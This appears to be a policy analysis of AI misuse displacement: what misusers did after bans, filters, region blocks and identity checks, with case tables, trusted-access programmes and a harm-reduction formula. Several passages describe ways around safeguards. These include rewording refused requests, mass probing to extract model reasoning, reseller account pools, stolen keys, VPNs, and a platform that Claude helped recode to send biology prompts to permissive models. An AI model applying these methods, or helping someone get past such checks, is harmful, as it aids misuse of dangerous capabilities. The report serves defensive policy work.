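| Downloaded variants (Hawkins and colleagues) | 15 million downloads in about two and a half years | About 15 images per download |

These thresholds are low. Most nudify sites give new visitors a few free images, so one image for every five visitors is plausible even if many came for something else. Someone who goes to the trouble of downloading a model of a particular person probably makes more than 15 images with it, though not all would be sexual. Grok at its peak therefore probably didn't produce more than the other two sources combined, and it may not have produced more than either one.

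Grok reached a comparable scale within days because X already had the users. It probably also led by a wide margin in images that strangers could see, since a nudify site sends its image to one customer, who may never share it. The public audience on X was part of the appeal, as ISD found that many people who request such images want to humiliate the woman in public.

Comparing Grok with the hotline data is more misleading. Grok produced an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, nearly three times the 8,029 AI images and videos that the IWF found in all of 2025. CCDH estimated a total for Grok using a broad definition that AI helped to apply, while the IWF counted only what its analysts found and assessed under British law.

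The definition of abuse material makes a large difference. In January 2026, an offender on a dark web forum shared 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok, which the IWF couldn't verify. Three of the images met the British criminal threshold, all in the least severe category. For the most severe child abuse material, the evidence still points to downloaded models, although it comes mostly from forums whose members avoid the alternatives.

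xAI was able to stop most of the misuse on X within about two weeks of its start. Nobody can do that to a model that people have already downloaded. British law therefore goes after the person who has the model. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, it's an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model designed to generate child abuse images.

Grok's output was unusually easy to measure because the chatbot posted its answers on a public network. If a chatbot with equally weak limits answered in private, perhaps only the company running it could count the images.

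## What misusers did after they were blocked

After xAI stopped Grok from undressing women in photos on X, some users kept asking it to for weeks. Others presumably took their photos to a nudify site, but nobody has counted them. When one route closes, some offenders stop and others move to a different one, a shift criminologists call displacement.

Researchers can treat bans, region blocks and filters as natural experiments, comparing what happened before and after a change they didn't control. The comparison is rough because AI companies often change several things at once, have no similar unaffected group to compare against, and choose which cases to publish. Even so, the published cases suggest that well-organised groups can replace banned accounts within days or weeks, and that filters on the strongest models hinder them more than bans do.

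### Ten blocks and their outcomes

The table sorts ten cases by what happened after a company banned an actor or a model refused to help.

| Outcome | Actor and block | What happened next | How fast | What the actor lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, new accounts | Platform serving virus researchers; Anthropic banned its accounts | Regained access; developers later used consumer subscriptions | Days | Claude's help with the most sensitive biology |
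| Same company, new accounts | Alibaba; Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fake accounts | Moved to a second pool | "Quickly" | Nothing reported |
| Same company, new accounts | "Stop News", a Russian propaganda operation; OpenAI banned its accounts | Returned to ChatGPT and added other companies' video tools | Within a year | Possibly some image generation |
| Another company | "A2Z", an influence operation; OpenAI banned its accounts | Same actor turned up on Claude | By the next year | Unknown |
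| Another company | Kenyan propagandist; OpenAI had apparently banned them before | Returned to ChatGPT and also used Claude | Unknown | Unknown |
| Went ahead without the model | User linked to Chinese police; ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign | Campaign ran without ChatGPT | About two weeks | Nothing obvious |
| Weaker or less guarded model | Zhipu; filters on Anthropic's Fable | Moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model | Not stated | Fable's hacking ability |
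| Weaker or less guarded model | Bird flu researcher; filters on Claude's stronger models | Used only older or smaller Claude models | Not stated | The stronger models' help |
| No return reported | Malian consultant; Anthropic banned the account | Surveillance system kept running on local models | No interruption | Help with further development |
| No return reported | Yemeni weapons group; Anthropic banned its accounts | Still had simulation software that worked offline | No interruption | Claude's programming help |

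The table leaves out MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release because MiniMax wasn't responding to a block. The switch still shows how quickly a company that sends thousands of requests through software can redirect them.

### Coming back with new accounts

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry and that can cause weeks of severe pain. The research could have helped people develop vaccines, but it could also have made the virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic investigated further because the work was due to take place at a military research institute.

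The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. It sent their prompts through a service with zero data retention. The platform's developers used separate accounts, some from resellers, to build and maintain the software.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the network that carried the traffic. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the developers had switched to consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, while the scientists who used the platform still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

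Before the ban, the platform could send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the developers changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and Anthropic found that Claude had written much of the code. The developers had described the job as a fix for a model that refused too much.

This change may matter more than the quick return, because Anthropic discovered the platform when its filter blocked a request. If the platform sends such requests elsewhere, Anthropic loses that warning, and the company that receives them may not recognise what they are. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit papers from it. The papers emphasised what the altered virus had lost instead of what it had gained. This emphasis could reflect a change in the research or only in the wording.

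How much a ban limits this kind of operator depends on both how long the operator takes to open new accounts and how long the company takes to find them. If an operator needs three days to recover from each ban and the company takes 30 days to find the new accounts, the operator has access for 30 of every 33 days, or 91% of the time. If the company finds them in three days, the operator has access only half the time. Finding accounts ten times as fast therefore reduces access far more than adding a day to the operator's recovery time.

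When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool it had in reserve. Banning accounts one at a time would presumably have disrupted Alibaba even less. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together, but that works only if it also finds any reserve accounts.

Operations with less money also come back. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed Stop News, a Russian operation that ran fake news outlets for readers in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI reported that it had banned another set of accounts working for the same outlets. The operation now made far fewer images with ChatGPT, and used it to write video scripts and sometimes prompts for other companies' video generators. One of its channels already had an AI-generated newsreader in January 2025, which OpenAI doesn't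 think its own models made.

The ban may have caused the fall in images, but there are other explanations. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online manipulation, also saw a drastic fall in the operation's AI images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators may have stopped making them because the images had made their work recognisable. The new videos didn't help them much either. The main X account had 172 followers, and the most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views.

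Scam centres often restart too. After WhatsApp banned groups that one Cambodian network used to find victims, the scammers tried to keep their existing victims by writing messages that claimed a competitor had falsely reported the network. Those victims may be worth more to a scammer than any one AI account.

### Settling for a weaker model

Zhipu wanted to train its GLM models on the hacking skills of the best American models, and the first Anthropic model it targeted was Fable. Fable's filters made the results so poor that Zhipu gave up on it. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

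Anthropic's filter kept Zhipu from getting what it wanted from Fable, but much of the misuse moved to a competitor's model, which did the hacking exercises while Opus 4.6 mostly graded its answers. Outsiders can't tell how much the filter slowed Zhipu down without knowing how much worse the competitor's model was than Fable.

The bird flu case is better evidence that a filter can limit harm. Over several weeks, a researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters reliably block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the whole conversation took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, on Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help with tasks such as data analysis and study design.

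Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but its estimate is plausible. Anthropic had found in tests that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which are stronger than the two models the researcher used, were far from able to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biology. The researcher may still have taken the harder questions to another company's model, where Anthropic wouldn't have seen them.

This kind of restriction also weakens over time unless the company keeps extending it, because companies retire old models and replace them with better cheap ones. The least guarded model available in 2028 may well be better than the best model from 2025. Open-weight models also raise the minimum capability available to anyone, since they trail the best closed models in hacking by only a few months.

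Some misusers got past refusals by rewording the request, without switching models. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese police academy student, but named ten citizens for "control" when the student rephrased the request. After refusals, the Turkish company that was manipulating Malaysian voters negotiated milder wording and kept building the same thing.

An AI company trying to copy Claude sent it over 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to make it reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. Even if Claude had resisted 99% of the test requests, about 120 would have succeeded. A filter that stops most attempts may not be enough against someone who can automate the search for methods that get through.

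### Trying another company

In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to the actor behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had shut down the year before. OpenAI describes this as hopping between models, which may be right, but the actor could also have been using Claude before the ban. Many of the groups in these reports use several companies' models at once, so a group that loses one account may simply use its others more.

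In a similar case, a propagandist in Kenya had Claude write batches of 50 posts praising the government's energy minister and attacking the opposition. Anthropic found the account after OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. If OpenAI had banned the person without sharing the tip, Anthropic might not have noticed the account, and the ban would have looked more successful than it was.

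Misusers can go ahead just as easily without the refusing company's model. The user linked to Chinese police, who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, apparently had colleagues trying out DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm that or tell which model, if any, wrote the campaign's material.

The campaign went badly, and probably would have even if ChatGPT hadn't refused. The user said social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The posts OpenAI found had almost no audience, and no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

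Repeat offending is also hard to define when the offender is an organisation. The same user's prompts described a website for harassing dissidents, which OpenAI had exposed in May 2024 and linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network. This person may not have used ChatGPT for such work before. Even if a ban permanently keeps out one employee, the employer can give the job to someone else.

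### What a ban can't undo

Anthropic's ban stopped the Malian consultant from using Claude for programming, but Mali's state security service still has the surveillance platform, which runs on local models.

The group developing guided rockets in Yemen was also prepared, deliberately or not, for losing access. Anthropic found that the group had built simulation tools that needed neither Claude nor other commercial engineering software. The ban may still have set the group back, because the group had been using Claude in place of software engineers. It probably still needed them, as its first test rocket seems to have failed.

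For projects like these, when the company notices matters more than whether the actor returns. If Anthropic had banned the consultant in the first week, Mali might have had no platform, or a later and worse one. Once the software worked, the ban could only stop improvements. A scammer who needs a model to answer every victim loses much more from a ban at any stage, at least until they open another account.

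### Why "no return seen" is ambiguous

Most of Anthropic's 44 case reports end with the ban, new detectors and sometimes a tip to the authorities, without recording whether the actor came back. The actor may have given up, moved to another company, downloaded a model, or returned with a better disguise. The company that issued the ban can directly see only a return, and only when the disguise fails.

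Better detection can make bans look less effective, because a company can count only the returns it recognises. For example, if a company bans 100 groups and 60 return, but its investigators recognise only 20 of those 60, it will record no return for 80 groups, even though 40 of them are back on its service. If the investigators instead recognise 45, the recorded returns more than double, although the groups are behaving as before.

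The returning groups that investigators recognise are unlikely to be typical. The developers of the virus researchers' platform kept working on the same software, and Stop News kept publishing on websites with the same names. Investigators have much less evidence to link a lone scammer to a blocked account if the scammer opens a new one in a different name and has no project to continue.

Reports may also come out too soon after a ban to record a return. Anthropic's report came out on 10 September 2026 and covered activity it had disrupted as late as August, so it had at most about six weeks to see the most recent misusers return. OpenAI reported the return of Stop News a year after its first report on the operation. A month without detected activity after a ban is therefore weak evidence that a misuser has stopped. OpenAI had described more than 40 networks by October 2025, but neither company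 has published the share that it later caught again.

### Region blocks

Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so everyone there who uses them has already got past one block. Both of the Chinese influence operations that OpenAI described in June 2026 used VPNs. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose American models over Chinese ones, even for posts attacking American AI.

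Such cases show that a determined user can get around a region block, but not how many people the block stops. Someone who finds ChatGPT unavailable and opens DeepSeek instead never appears in an American company's records. Chinese police teams that use local models may have chosen them for security reasons rather than because of a block.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by firms in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, could no longer buy Claude in its own name. Anthropic gives national security as the reason. The rule's effect is hard to measure. The seven companies Anthropic accuses of copying Claude are all based in China, where the older block already applied, so their campaigns don't show whether the new rule works.

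Anthropic hasn't published how many foreign subsidiaries lost access or what they did next, which would be more informative. MiniMax's hidden ownership of a reseller suggests one way such a rule can fail. Anthropic doesn't say when MiniMax set it up, so it may not have been a response to the rule.

A region block can also make it harder for the provider to track users. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that sellers on Chinese shopping sites and Telegram offered individual Claude accounts, and that resellers of API access became common more recently. The resellers appeal to start-ups and other professional users because their service is more reliable. This would make sense if Anthropic keeps banning individual accounts, because a reseller with a large pool of accounts can replace a banned one without its customer noticing. If enforcement did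 push buyers from single accounts to pools, Anthropic can no longer easily tell apart users it could previously follow one by one.

### Identity checks and the price of resold access

Anthropic began its identity checks in April 2026. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026) called them a heavy blow to Chinese users, although Anthropic was introducing them gradually.

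If the checks had made accounts scarce, the price of resold access should have risen. Weeks later, resellers in China were offering Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, which cited research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. The low price might suggest that the checks had no effect, but it doesn't prove it.

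A reseller's price is a poor guide to the cost of real accounts, however, because some resellers substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. For example, a customer might pay $10 for usage that would cost $100 from Anthropic. If the reseller paid full price for the Claude answers and used a model that would cost $3 for the same usage to supply the rest, it would break even with about 7% of the answers coming from Claude. A check that made real accounts more expensive might therefore lead resellers to substitute more often instead of raising their prices. Resellers that use stolen keys avoid the check.

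A useful test of the checks would compare the price of verified accounts, and the share of answers that really came from Claude, before and after April, but there doesn't seem to be published data over time for either. The volume of misuse is also inconclusive. Alibaba was copying Claude between May and July, after the checks had begun, so they evidently didn't stop the largest known campaign. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of Alibaba's accounts ever faced a check.

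ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), which appears to be Qian's own account of the research, argues that each new control, from region blocks to live face checks, has produced a matching trade in evading it, including the harvesting of strangers' biometric data. This trade shows that some buyers can pay to get past a check. It also suggests that the checks make access more expensive, since buyers would otherwise have no reason to pay for evasion.

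### How this compares with ordinary crime

Criminologists have better data on displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better locks or security cameras. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected area or target, in 27%. Where crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

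The AI misusers in the companies' reports probably move elsewhere after being blocked more often than burglars do. A propagandist can open another chatbot in a minute, while a burglar has to find another street and learn its risks. The companies also report their most notable cases, which tend to involve organised groups with money and staff. The crime studies include many people who took an easy opportunity and gave up once it became harder.

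Requests on X for Grok to alter pictures of women had fallen sharply by March. Some of the people who stopped probably lost interest, particularly those who had joined in because the results were public. Others may have moved to nudify sites, where fewer people would see what they were doing.

Guerette and Bowers could measure displacement because the studies they reviewed also counted crimes in nearby places. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the equivalent for AI misuse by checking how many of the people each company bans turn up at the other two. They sometimes do this for a single case, as with the tip that led Anthropic to the Kenyan propagandist. The comparison would still miss anyone who had moved to a downloaded model.

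## Where safeguards and identity checks could sit

Companies and governments can make misuse harder at many points, from account sign-up to custom DNA synthesis. The table lists nine of these points.

| Place | Access channels it covers | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check for everyone at sign-up | Consumer apps, API, coding agents | Stolen key, reseller or false documents |
| Identity check after a suspicious signal | Consumer apps, API, coding agents | Avoiding the signal |
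| Check before access to powerful capabilities | Every channel through which the provider sells the model | A weaker or less guarded model |
| Duty on cloud companies and resellers to know their customers | Cloud platforms and rented servers | A reseller that ignores the law |
| Protection of customers' keys | API, enterprise tenants, cloud platforms | Staying inside the customer's systems |
| Keeping records of high-risk use | Every channel that a provider or cloud company runs | An intermediary with zero data retention |
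| Duties on hosts of open-weight models | Hosted open-weight models | Another host, or self-hosting |
| Safeguards built into the weights | Hosted and self-hosted open-weight models | Retraining the model |
| Checks outside AI | All, including self-hosted models | Harm that needs no app store, payment or laboratory |

### Sign-up and suspicious signals

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every new user for an identity document. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company occasionally asks for one and makes no exceptions for the people it asks.

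OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 and gave those that passed access to its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now uses two kinds of check. For a business check, the organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration or tax number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. For an identity check, a person shows a physical government ID from a supported country and sometimes takes a selfie. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs.

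If the companies checked everyone's identity, the checks would burden large account pools most. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a pool like the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used would need 5,380 people willing to show their documents. The staff of the three Iranian propaganda bodies used three accounts and would have needed only three people with acceptable documents. A universal check would probably do more against reselling and distillation than against a small group with a serious aim, and it would not prevent the use of stolen keys.

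Anthropic checks fewer people. It may ask for documents when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of them misusers, and its warning signals flag 60% of the misusers and 1% of everyone else. If the company checked only the people flagged, it would collect identity documents from 10,590 people instead of a million, but it would never check 400 of the misusers.

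A user who fails Anthropic's check loses their account, while a user who fails OpenAI's organisation check only misses out on more access. Anthropic's approach is better suited to removing misusers, but it also does more harm to an innocent user when the signal is mistaken.

### Hacking abilities

Both companies apply their strictest checks to particular abilities, mainly in hacking and biology. Their models refuse or block some requests from ordinary users, and a trusted access programme relaxes those limits for people the company has verified.

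Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming software flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised tests | Up to 25 |

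A small security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access but has no recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. It must also have public information about its testing services, at least two certified testers, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent in all three tiers.

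Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Individuals must prove who they are and describe their work, and organisations must also confirm that they have certain security measures. This is a fairly light check, and descriptions can be false. In one of the weapons cases, a user whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer claimed to work for one in the American defence sector. That user was talking to Claude rather than to a reviewer, but a reviewer who relied on the applicant's description could make the same mistake.

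OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work, which individuals can apply for, and a Red tier for advanced security testing, which is limited to organisations. The strongest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards even for approved Blue users. Organisations in the Red tier need separate approval to use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, and their API requests must come from network addresses they have registered.

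Individual Daybreak users also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for existing members, but OpenAI's help page now gives 1 October. The key makes it much harder to steal a verified account, but the verified person can still give the key away or sell it.

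### Biology and the problem of intent

Anthropic argues that filters alone cannot make biology safe, because the same request can come from someone making a vaccine or someone making a weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Scientists who make live vaccines also have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

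Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Even their stated intentions would therefore have misled a reviewer. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and later defected, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion.

Two cases in Anthropic's September report show the same difficulty with the company's own filters. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms and software to optimise them. The aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered substances that paralyse. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The biology filter let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop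 novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to verified users and record what those users do.

The argument is convincing about filters but less so about verification, which doesn't reveal intent either. Nearly everyone at Biopreparat would have passed a check on identity and employer. Such a check can stop an impostor or a lone amateur, and it gives the company someone to hold responsible. It works against a state programme staffed by real scientists only if the company also refuses certain institutions or countries.

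Anthropic runs a similar check for hacking. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These judgements depend on where applicants work and for whom, so some honest applicants will fail.

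OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires that the research fit the institution's mission, and that the institution name someone responsible for threats from its own staff and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. This is one of the few arrangements that would alert a provider to misuse by an organisation's own employees, although it depends on the employer noticing the misuse and reporting it.

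OpenAI also has a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, which eligible organisations worldwide can apply to use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Buying a subscription doesn't give access to it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

Without a programme for trusted users, a company has to apply the same limits to everybody. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests, but the filter still blocked professional virology, toxicology and molecular design. Later that month, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government to set up access for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification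 Program now offers verified professionals less restrictive safeguards.

### Cloud companies and resellers

A provider can verify its own customers and still know little about people who buy through a cloud company. In its hacking programme, Anthropic therefore makes cloud customers link their Amazon, Google or Microsoft account to an Anthropic account, then verifies them itself.

Anthropic also limits how verified customers can share their access. A security firm that wants to use its special access for clients needs separate approval for each service. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff use the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let the firm's customers send their own prompts to the model. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell or relay their access, and refers those who want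 to serve clients to a separate partner programme.

These terms bind only companies that sign them. Most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity, who are unlikely to check their customers' identities. A know-your-customer requirement would have more effect on legitimate intermediaries, such as the service with zero data retention that carried prompts for the virus researchers' platform. Such a business has contracts to lose and could ask its customers who their own users are.

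The United States has been slow to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. A January 2021 presidential order directed the Commerce Department to impose this requirement, and the department proposed a rule three years later. More than a year after that, the rule was still only a proposal. It would require American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses. Another part, which would have made cloud companies report foreign customers training powerful AI models, relied on a second order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

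The proposed rule covers rented computing power on which customers run their own software. It would apply to a foreign hacker who rents an American server to run a downloaded model, but probably not to one who pays a company for answers from a model it hosts. It also would not apply to a hacker who rents a server that has no connection to an American cloud company.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which still needed the Senate's approval to become law. The bill would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of advanced American chips over the internet, much as it already restricts exports of the chips themselves. Cloud companies could hardly comply without knowing who their customers are, though the bill isn't an identity law. Neither the bill nor the existing export controls would identify people who use Claude or ChatGPT through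 an ordinary account.

### Customers' keys

An identity check cannot stop someone who holds a verified customer's key, so Anthropic has begun to set rules for keys in its hacking programme. Organisations with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they will have to stop using API keys, as higher tiers already must. Their software will instead prove where it is running and receive a short-lived credential.

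The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. If the owner had replaced the key every seven days, the stolen one would have worked for at most seven days, and for three and a half on average if the thieves took it at a random time. But an intruder who stays in the customer's systems can take the next key too, as the malicious software in the fake reseller cases did with new logins. Short-lived keys are most useful against people who find old keys in public code, which is how most stolen keys leak.

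OpenAI requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from registered network addresses. This would block a thief who copies a customer's key and uses it from a rented server, but one working from inside the customer's network could still get through.

These rules cover only customers with unusual access, but nearly every victim in the reported thefts was an ordinary customer. Extending the rules to everyone would probably stop more misuse than adding another identity check at sign-up. Most of the extra work would fall on small developers, who would have to change software that now works with one permanent key. Providers could ease the change by having new keys expire by default and leaving old ones alone for a while.

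### Records of high-risk use

Anthropic dropped its 30-day storage rule for eligible customers less than three months after the rule began with Fable 5. It did so after companies objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Many of the objections came from regulated industries such as banking.

Anthropic plans to offer its replacement, in which customers store the data themselves, on its own services and on the three big cloud platforms. The system is free, but customers who keep the data in their own cloud account pay for the storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Wells Fargo's security chief said the bank had helped design it.

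Anthropic and OpenAI both connect trusted access to data retention, with exceptions. Anthropic requires retention for verified hacking work, but customers who already have an exemption for its strongest models can keep it for their internal work. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, and customers who have zero data retention must set up OpenAI's similar system for spotting misuse before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

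Anthropic said in October that Amazon's Bedrock didn't yet support human review of automated warnings, which the hacking programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore admitted only Bedrock customers that were exempt from data storage. Oddly, this excluded customers who were willing to have their data stored.

A large bank with its own security team is probably a low risk even if the provider keeps no records of its use. An intermediary that passes on requests from people it hasn't identified is a much higher risk. A provider could therefore offer zero data retention only to customers who use the model themselves, and require records from anyone who serves outside users.

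### Hosts of open-weight models and the weights themselves

A company that hosts open-weight models could filter requests, keep records and check identities much as OpenAI does, but it has less reason to. AWS stores flagged requests but exempts those sent to open-weight models.

A legal duty on hosts would affect attackers who rent DeepSeek's models or pay for their answers instead of running the models themselves. These attackers would have to find a less careful host or pay for their own chips. But any company in any country can host the same model files, so a duty in one country mainly moves customers elsewhere. It could also push the most careful attackers onto their own machines, where investigators would not see what they do.

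Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, can remove a harmful variant before many people download it. After that, only a law against possession, like Britain's for models that generate child abuse images, covers people who already have a copy.

Developers can also build protection into the model before they release it. Refusals are the usual method, but users can train them out. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the refusals isn't enough to give users a dangerous skill. Somebody with the missing material could still teach it to the model. In Anthropic's research on distillation, a copied model gained dangerous skills from exchanges that contained little about them, which is another reason to doubt that leaving material out will work.

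In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. This duty can only affect future releases.

### Checks outside AI

Some safeguards work whichever model a misuser chooses, because they apply to something else the misuser needs. For example, app stores review the apps they sell, and payment companies can refuse a customer.

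Anthropic found that the Chinese studio behind the dating apps had built part of each app to become active only while Apple or Google was reviewing it. The studio also disguised the similarities between more than 20 versions and could hide the feature that sent payments to outside companies. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the details. Anthropic could see the conversations, which the stores' reviewers could not, but it could not see the payments, so each side needed the other's information to recognise the scam.

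Payment companies can disrupt businesses more than individuals. A nudify site needs a steady income, while someone who makes such images at home doesn't need a payment company. Some sites had already used cryptocurrency intermediaries to take card payments.

A biological design from any AI model is harmless until somebody makes the organism or toxin. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying, and many large manufacturers do this voluntarily. The US government adopted a policy in 2024 that federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. Screening applies whether the design came from Claude or a self-hosted model. However, a redesigned toxin may not resemble any known dangerous sequence, so detecting it would require a better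 method than simple comparison.

Ordinary security is the equivalent defence against hacking. Britain's NCSC thinks basic security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, and updating software works equally well whether the attacker uses Claude, DeepSeek or no AI. But security practice doesn't help a woman whose photograph somebody has altered, so defences outside AI can't replace every check on access.

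### Objections to identity checks

Many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want attached to their name. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about how Anthropic would store and use their documents when it announced identity checks. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them and shares them only when the law requires.

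That reply addresses the worry about training but not the risk of theft or government demands for the data. The breach at Mercor showed that thieves can reach personal data held by the AI industry's contractors. A dissident has good reason to fear any record that links a passport to an account. Companies can reduce the danger by deleting identity documents soon after checking them, and above all by asking fewer people for them.

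Checks also exclude legitimate users. In the OpenAI forum post *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer described how the system rejected a Taiwanese ID because it was in Chinese and the account was in English. The developer changed the account to match the English name on a passport but couldn't try again. OpenAI doesn't let its staff manually overturn results. OpenAI also admitted that a technical error in its verification process had led it to remove access from some Daybreak users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of success. One forum post can't show how common such failures are, and neither company publishes the share of honest applicants it rejects.

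The number of honest people an identity check shuts out depends mostly on how many people have to take it. If 1% of honest people fail, a service that checks ten million users shuts out about 100,000 of them. If it checks only the 50,000 who want advanced hacking or biology tools, about 500 honest people are denied those tools, but they can still use the ordinary service.

Another objection is that criminals can beat the checks. The hotel hacker who turned to AI companies, GTG-50020, ran an operation that opened accounts on financial and shopping sites, got them through automated identity checks and stored them for later. The actor also lured victims to a fake verification page, had them complete a real check and took over the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report that the actor used either method against an AI company, but the checks on those sites were similar.

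An identity check can be worthwhile even if some people get past it. Each false or stolen identity takes money or effort to obtain, which matters to somebody who needs 5,000 accounts but probably matters little to a determined criminal who needs only one. Physical security keys should also make a stolen session less useful when the real user has to sign in again.

The most important objection to this approach is that misusers can switch to open-weight models, which they can use without an identity check. The strength of this objection depends on how good a substitute those models are.

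### How much harm a check would prevent

Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of all harm from AI misuse comes through one access channel and a check there stops 80% of it. The check would remove 40% of all harm if everyone it stopped gave up, and less if some of them switched to another channel.

Now suppose that people responsible for three-quarters of the stopped harm move to another channel, where they are 60% as effective as before. Three-quarters of 40% is 30%, and 60% of that is 18%. The check therefore reduces total harm by 22%, a little over half of what it seemed to achieve. As a formula:

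net reduction = share of harm on the channel × share stopped × (1 − share who move × effectiveness they keep)

The next table makes each assumption worse by 20 percentage points while leaving the other three alone.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Net reduction in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22% |
| Share of all harm on the channel | 50% | 30% | 13.2% |
| Effectiveness kept after moving | 60% | 80% | 16% |
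| Share of the channel's harm that the check stops | 80% | 60% | 16.5% |
| Share who move | 75% | 95% | 17.2% |

The share of harm on the channel matters most of the four numbers because it limits how much harm a check there can prevent. If a channel carries only 10% of the harm, even a perfect check that nobody evades can't remove more than 10%. This share is also the least certain of the four, since the available counts mostly measure accounts or requests rather than harm.

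The share of harm that a check stops is easy to overestimate. A check might stop 80% of the people who misuse a channel, but if most of them are careless and cause little harm, it might stop only 30% of the harm. With the other figures unchanged, the net reduction would then be about 8%.

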